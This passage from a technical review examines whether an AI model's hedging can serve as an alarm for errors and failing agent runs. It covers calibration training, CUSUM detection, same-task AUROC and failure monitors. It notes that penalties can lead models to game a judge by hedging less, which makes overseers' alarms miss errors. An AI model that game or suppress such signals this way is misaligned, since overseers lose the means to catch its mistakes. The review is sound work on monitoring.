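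The closest published example of training against a hedge counter comes from image captioning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a penalty to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. Each caption has an allowance of free hedges that grows with its length, and beyond it,

reward = original reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges).

One hedge over the allowance reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. The penalty has a reasonable purpose, but it gives a model an incentive to stop at the allowance however uncertain it is. An overseer who used the number of hedges as a warning of errors might then struggle to tell the most doubtful captions from the moderately doubtful ones.

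A developer could create similar pressure by accident. For example, an alarm might flag sessions with many hedges, and the developer might leave those sessions out of the next round of training data. The next model would then learn from text with fewer hedges and might set off fewer alarms while making just as many mistakes. An overseer who can read internal signals has other evidence, though those signals have their own weaknesses.

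### Matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty

Training can also make hedges more informative. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduce faithful uncertainty tuning, which uses a model's own answers as training data:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A program estimates the confidence of each answer from the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
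3. Another model rewrites the answer with a matching phrase, such as "possible" for a confidence of 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. The original model trains on the rewritten answers.

The method doesn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong, because it aims to change only how the model expresses uncertainty. On PopQA, it raised OLMo 2 13B's score on Yona and colleagues' faithfulness measure from 0.52 to 0.78. Without this training, the model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. The improvement carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

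However, a simple alarm could miss the new wording. None of the nine phrases in the training data is on the eight-item list used earlier to calculate a hedging rate, so a program using that list could record no hedging from a model that constantly expresses doubt. After training, 54% of the model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A sentence such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" also reads as a denial, even though Elsley is the model's best guess. Developers could choose clearer phrases, since an alternative set that included "maybe" and "good chance" scored 0.80.

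Faithful hedges still don't reveal every error. Eikema and colleagues note that the method can't prevent a model from being confidently wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it learns from the training to call that answer certain.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each. All three extra answers supported the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Hedges matched to this agreement would miss these six errors. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. Three extra answers give only a coarse measure of agreement, and 17 errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that agreement may not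 be the best target for hedges.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

An alternative is to train on correctness itself. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models. Each model learned to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The team read the estimate from a probe, so the study concerns internal confidence, not hedging.

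On topics kept out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the numbers the untrained models had stated in words. Some of that gap may come from the change of format. The more important finding is what the trained confidence measured. On questions close to the training data, it followed accuracy. On more distant ones, it followed output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right:

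consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options).

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score based on consistency would rate the wrong answer as very safe.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test covered different specialities, the correlation was stronger with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine.

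Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones and produce the same internal signal. More training on one subject may teach a model where it tends to fail in that subject, but not how to recognise confident errors in other subjects. The experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so models that can check their work might do better.

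If trained hedges behave in the same way, "very likely" might reflect how often the model is right while the user asks about a familiar subject, but only how strongly it believes its answer after the user moves to an unfamiliar one.

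## Turning the signal into an alarm

The models in the study of factual questions got nearly half their answers wrong. Many deployed assistants make fewer errors, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false.

### When errors are rare

In that study, an alarm that flagged every hedged answer would have had a recall of 24.7% and a false positive rate of 11.1%. If both rates carried over to an assistant that answers 10,000 questions, the results would be:

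| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 247 | 25 |
| Right answers flagged | 999 | 1,099 |
| Precision | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong answers missed | 753 | 75 |

A reviewer would read about five flagged answers to find one error in the first case and about 45 in the second. That is still roughly twice as efficient as checking answers at random. But unflagged answers are only slightly more reliable than average, since 8.6% of them would be wrong at a 10% error rate.

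For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 2.7% in the first case and 0.25% in the second. Neither recall nor the false positive rate is likely to carry over exactly, because a model may hedge less on easier questions, so a deployer has to measure both.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

One hedge is weak evidence, so an alarm for drift has to combine many sentences. A standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running score of the evidence that a rate has changed. Each sentence adds the logarithm of a ratio to the score. The ratio is the probability of that kind of sentence after the change divided by its probability before.

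Suppose the hedging rate is normally 10% and the overseer wants to detect a rise to 20%. A hedged sentence adds ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Any other sentence adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + value of the sentence).

A hedged sentence adds 0.693 to the score and a plain one subtracts 0.118, but the score never falls below zero. If five sentences are plain, hedged, plain, plain and hedged, the scores after each are 0, 0.69, 0.58, 0.46 and 1.15. About six plain sentences cancel one hedge. While the hedging rate stays at 10%, the score keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it climbs by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 per sentence.

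The alarm fires when the score reaches a threshold *h*. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e^*h* observations. A threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21, therefore keeps false alarms to at most about one per 10,000 sentences on average. The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average climb after the change, an approximation given in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023):

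9.21 / 0.0444 ≈ 207 sentences.

At five sentences a turn, that delay is about 41 turns, while the average chat in Pendyala's main dataset had about six replies. Halving the threshold would cut the delay to about 104 sentences, but the guarantee would weaken to one false alarm per 100 sentences. The true interval between false alarms can be much longer than the guaranteed minimum, so a deployer who simulates the rule may find a lower threshold is enough.

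Replacing CUSUM with another rule would not shorten the delay much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that no rule has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so the statistician Gary Lorden compared rules by their worst-case delay. By that standard, CUSUM is close to the best possible when the limit on false alarms is strict. Much faster detection therefore requires a larger change or a more informative signal. For example, a rise from 10% to 40% would take only about 30 sentences to detect.

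*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a model starts making things up. It estimates that a set of 33 features provides about 3.5 units of evidence per token, compared with 0.044 per sentence for hedging in the example above. At that rate, the evidence would reach the same threshold in about three tokens, but the estimate may be too optimistic because it treats the features as independent.

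The hedging example also assumes that sentences are independent, which they rarely are. Uncertainty about one step may lead a model to hedge three sentences in a row, and such clusters can set off false alarms more often than the guarantee allows. The rule also needs the correct normal rate. If a model normally hedges 15% of its sentences, the score in a rule built for 10% will drift upward and eventually set off an alarm even though the model's hedging hasn't changed.

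Even with the right baseline, CUSUM detects a change but not its cause, so a move to a harder topic would also trigger it. In the study of reasoning traces, the median hedging rate was about 10% on olympiad mathematics and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is the kind of change this alarm is meant to detect.

### Failed and successful runs of the same task

Task difficulty can also make an alarm look better in tests than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using agents that had attempted the same tasks several times.

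A predictor can have a high AUROC across tasks even if it can't distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task. For example, one agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores the content of the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 are ties. Its AUROC across both tasks is (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because every run has the same score.

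In the large test sets, over 99.9% of the pairs behind the usual AUROC compared runs of different tasks or by different models. The team therefore also calculated a same-task AUROC, which compares only failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. For one predictor, on about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, the results were:

| Turns observed | Usual AUROC | Same-task AUROC | Skill above chance that survives |
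|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 | 62% |

The last column is calculated by subtracting 0.5 from both AUROCs and dividing the second result by the first. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 on the usual measure and 0.500 on the same-task one.

With a stronger model, the signal almost disappeared when runs on the same task were compared. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the usual AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67 over the first twenty turns, but the same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. In another collection with 17 models, failures by more capable models were generally harder to predict. The same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

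Probes on hidden states did no better early in a run, averaging about 0.51 in two models. The text-based predictors used word frequencies, message length, repetition and error counts, so they could have picked up hedging if it helped, but nobody tested hedging separately.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs under two fixed token budgets to see when stopping them early would let an agent solve more tasks. To help after five turns, a monitor needed a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller one. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

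Information about difficulty was far more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. With two million tokens, a policy that used success rates from another model solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in rotation. A hedging signal that mostly reflects difficulty might therefore still help choose tasks, even if it can't identify a failing run.

### Early-warning systems that use more than wording

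Other monitors look for loops, failed tool calls and misunderstandings between the agent and the user. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, score each step of a customer-service session on four signals:

- how improbable the words that carry the content were, according to the model's own probabilities;
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages;
- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the agent's request;
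- how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

The step's risk is the largest of the four after weighting. The session score combines the worst step with the average of the worst few, so a long stretch of routine turns can't obscure one serious breakdown. TRACER doesn't count hedges, intensifiers or apologies.

The score's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across three models and three types of service task, compared with 0.29 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The warnings also came early. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its threshold within the first fifth of the session in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks.

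Those detection figures cover only failed sessions, so they don't measure false alarms, which may be very common. The AUROC for the retail tasks was only 0.67. If the early score had the same AUROC, a threshold that caught 97% of failures would also flag at least 31% of successful sessions. If the scores of failed and successful sessions also followed bell curves of equal width, that threshold would flag about 90% of successful sessions.

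Task difficulty is a possible confound here too, because the AUROCs pool different tasks. On the same benchmark, with other models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure using only the results of other attempts at the same task. Their median AUROC was 0.855, higher than any of TRACER's.

Baidya and colleagues built their monitor around the finding that only a few turns, often late ones, strongly indicate failure. A small language model converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers. One predictor estimates the risk of failure from that list, while another learns which turns matter most, using only the final outcomes of past sessions. A final component combines their outputs and decides whether to alert or wait.

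The monitor has no fixed lead time, because the operator chooses how much accuracy to trade for speed. In customer-support chats, an alarm that used only the turn-level evidence reached 89% accuracy at its best setting, compared with 81% for one that also used the early risk estimate. But the turn-level alarm waited longer, and its overall balance of accuracy and speed was worse.

The full system's best accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across five datasets. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed failures equally, so these figures don't show how many good sessions the system would interrupt. If 20% of sessions fail, a monitor that never alerts is 80% accurate. The system's monitor reads the whole conversation, including any hedges, but the team didn't test it with the hedges removed.

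*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports detection at fixed false-alarm rates. Its main monitor uses 31 measures of what an agent has visibly done, such as repeated clicks and page errors. Six record whether the agent's reasoning text mentions an ineffective action, the wrong page or a fault in the website. A second version adds 18 measures of how much the agent's choices vary when it decides on the same step ten times.

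A failed run counted as detected only if the monitor stopped it after its first serious uncorrected error and before it ended:

| Successful runs stopped, at most | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible behaviour | 19.0% | 28.9% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Visible behaviour and repeated choices | 19.9% | 32.0% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Internal signals | 20.5% | 29.6% | 37.2% | 41.1% |
| Stated confidence | 6.9% | 14.6% | 17.8% | 21.1% |

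The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best threshold for each column using the same runs. In one run, GPT-5.2 had to search for cats in Seattle, but the location box already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent kept retyping the city, and its text was added to the end. The monitor for visible behaviour raised an alarm ten steps before the test environment's own check for repeated actions ended the run. The monitor based on internal signals never raised one.

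This study also comes closest to isolating how much the wording contributes. Pan and colleagues retrained the combined monitor with each group of related measures removed, including those based on the reasoning text. No removal lowered the average AUROC by more than 0.0049, which was within the variation between models and benchmarks. The remaining measures may carry much of the same information, which also seemed to be the case when Hayes and colleagues deleted hedges from complete answers. The text measures also detect specific complaints rather than hedges, so it is still unknown how useful hedging would be in a monitor like this.

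### Choosing a response

Whether an alarm is precise enough depends on what happens when it fires. Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a real error and *c* the cost of acting on a false alarm, in the same units. Acting pays on average when

precision > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Storage, and clutter in later analysis | Very low |
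| Run a second check | Another model call and a short delay | Low |
| Ask a person to review | Minutes of attention, and perhaps less trust in later alarms | Depends on how costly an error is |
| Pause the session | A waiting user or a stalled task | Higher, especially for urgent work |
| Restart the task | The work so far, and the risk that the new attempt fails | High, unless useful work carries over |

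A second check can make a weak alarm more useful. In an invented example, the hedge alarm flags 25 of 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. A second model then checks the flagged answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A person reviewing only the rejected answers would see 20 errors and 10 false alarms, which raises precision from 20% to 67%. The second check would not find the 75 errors that the hedge alarm missed.

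The second check doesn't have to be a large model. On the hardware Baidya and colleagues tested, their monitor cost at most 0.0025 cents per turn, while asking GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents.

Human review takes about as long whether the alarm is right or wrong. If each review takes three minutes, the hedge alarm would require 15 minutes of reading for each error found when the error rate is 10%, and over two hours when it is 1%. That could be reasonable for medical advice but not for film recommendations.

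Pausing a session so that someone can inspect it mainly delays the work, but a pause that changes what the agent does next is riskier. In a question-answering test by Vasudev and colleagues, an agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone and 51% when their critic could undo its actions. Undoing actions at random at the same rate gave 49%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed.

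Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Letting the agent finish the task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

Restarting throws away the most work, but the loss depends on what the new attempt can reuse. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to read a coding agent's task and its eight most recent steps, including its written thoughts. When the monitor predicted failure, the agent started again, either from scratch or with the option of using its earlier edits. With a target false positive rate of 25%, the published rates imply these results per 1,000 runs of Qwen3.6-27B:

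| | From scratch | With earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs that would have failed | 228 | 228 |
| Of these, rescued | 46 | 66 |
| Stopped runs that would have succeeded | 160 | 160 |
| Of these, lost | 44 | 14 |
| Net change in successes | +2 | +52 |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

The alarm's precision was 59% in both cases. If we count only successes gained and lost, restarting from scratch breaks even at a precision of 58%, and restarting with the edits breaks even at 23%. The hedge alarm in the first example had a precision of 20%, which would be too low for either kind of restart, although it was measured on factual questions rather than code.

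### The minimum test before deployment

These results suggest four requirements for anyone who wants to use drift as an alarm:

1. Measure a baseline for each model. The deployer should record the normal rates of hedges, intensifiers and apologies for each model, prompt and type of task, turn by turn. Training can change wording without changing accuracy, so every model update calls for a new baseline.
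2. Compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. The comparison should use fixed points, such as turn 5 or turn 10, not fractions of the finished run.
3. Test on held-out sessions. The deployer should choose the word list and the threshold on one set of tasks and measure performance on others. The test set should include successful sessions in which the topic changes or gets harder.
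4. Include a control without the alarm. In a random half of sessions, the alarm should trigger the planned response. In the other half, it should only record when it would have fired.

The same-task comparison needs repeated attempts, because a task is informative only if it has at least one failure and one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *n* attempts include at least one of each is 1 − *q*^*n* − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, this chance is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten.

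A drift alarm should also beat simpler ones, such as those based on the number of steps or failed tool calls. In tests by Wang and colleagues, their trained monitor and an alarm based only on step count each caught 34.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures at the strictest setting, but the step-count alarm fired later and saved fewer tokens. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 30.5% of failures and the step-count alarm caught 19.8%.

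Held-out results should include the false positive rate per session as well as per sentence. A CUSUM alarm with a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 sentences could produce about 20 false alarms in 1,000 sessions of 200 sentences each. With 400 successful test sessions, a measured false positive rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to detect a large loss like the 26-point drop they found in one agent. The control would need about 2,600 sessions in each half to reliably detect a small benefit, such as an improvement from 80% to 83%.

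In a pilot that runs each task once with the alarm and once without it, chance can also look like an effect of the alarm. If an agent solves every task half the time, the alarm would appear to rescue half its failures and ruin half its successes, even if it did nothing. Running the tasks twice without the alarm shows how many outcomes change by chance. Another set of runs, with alarms at random moments but at the same overall rate, would show whether the timing of the drift signal adds anything beyond the effect of the response itself.
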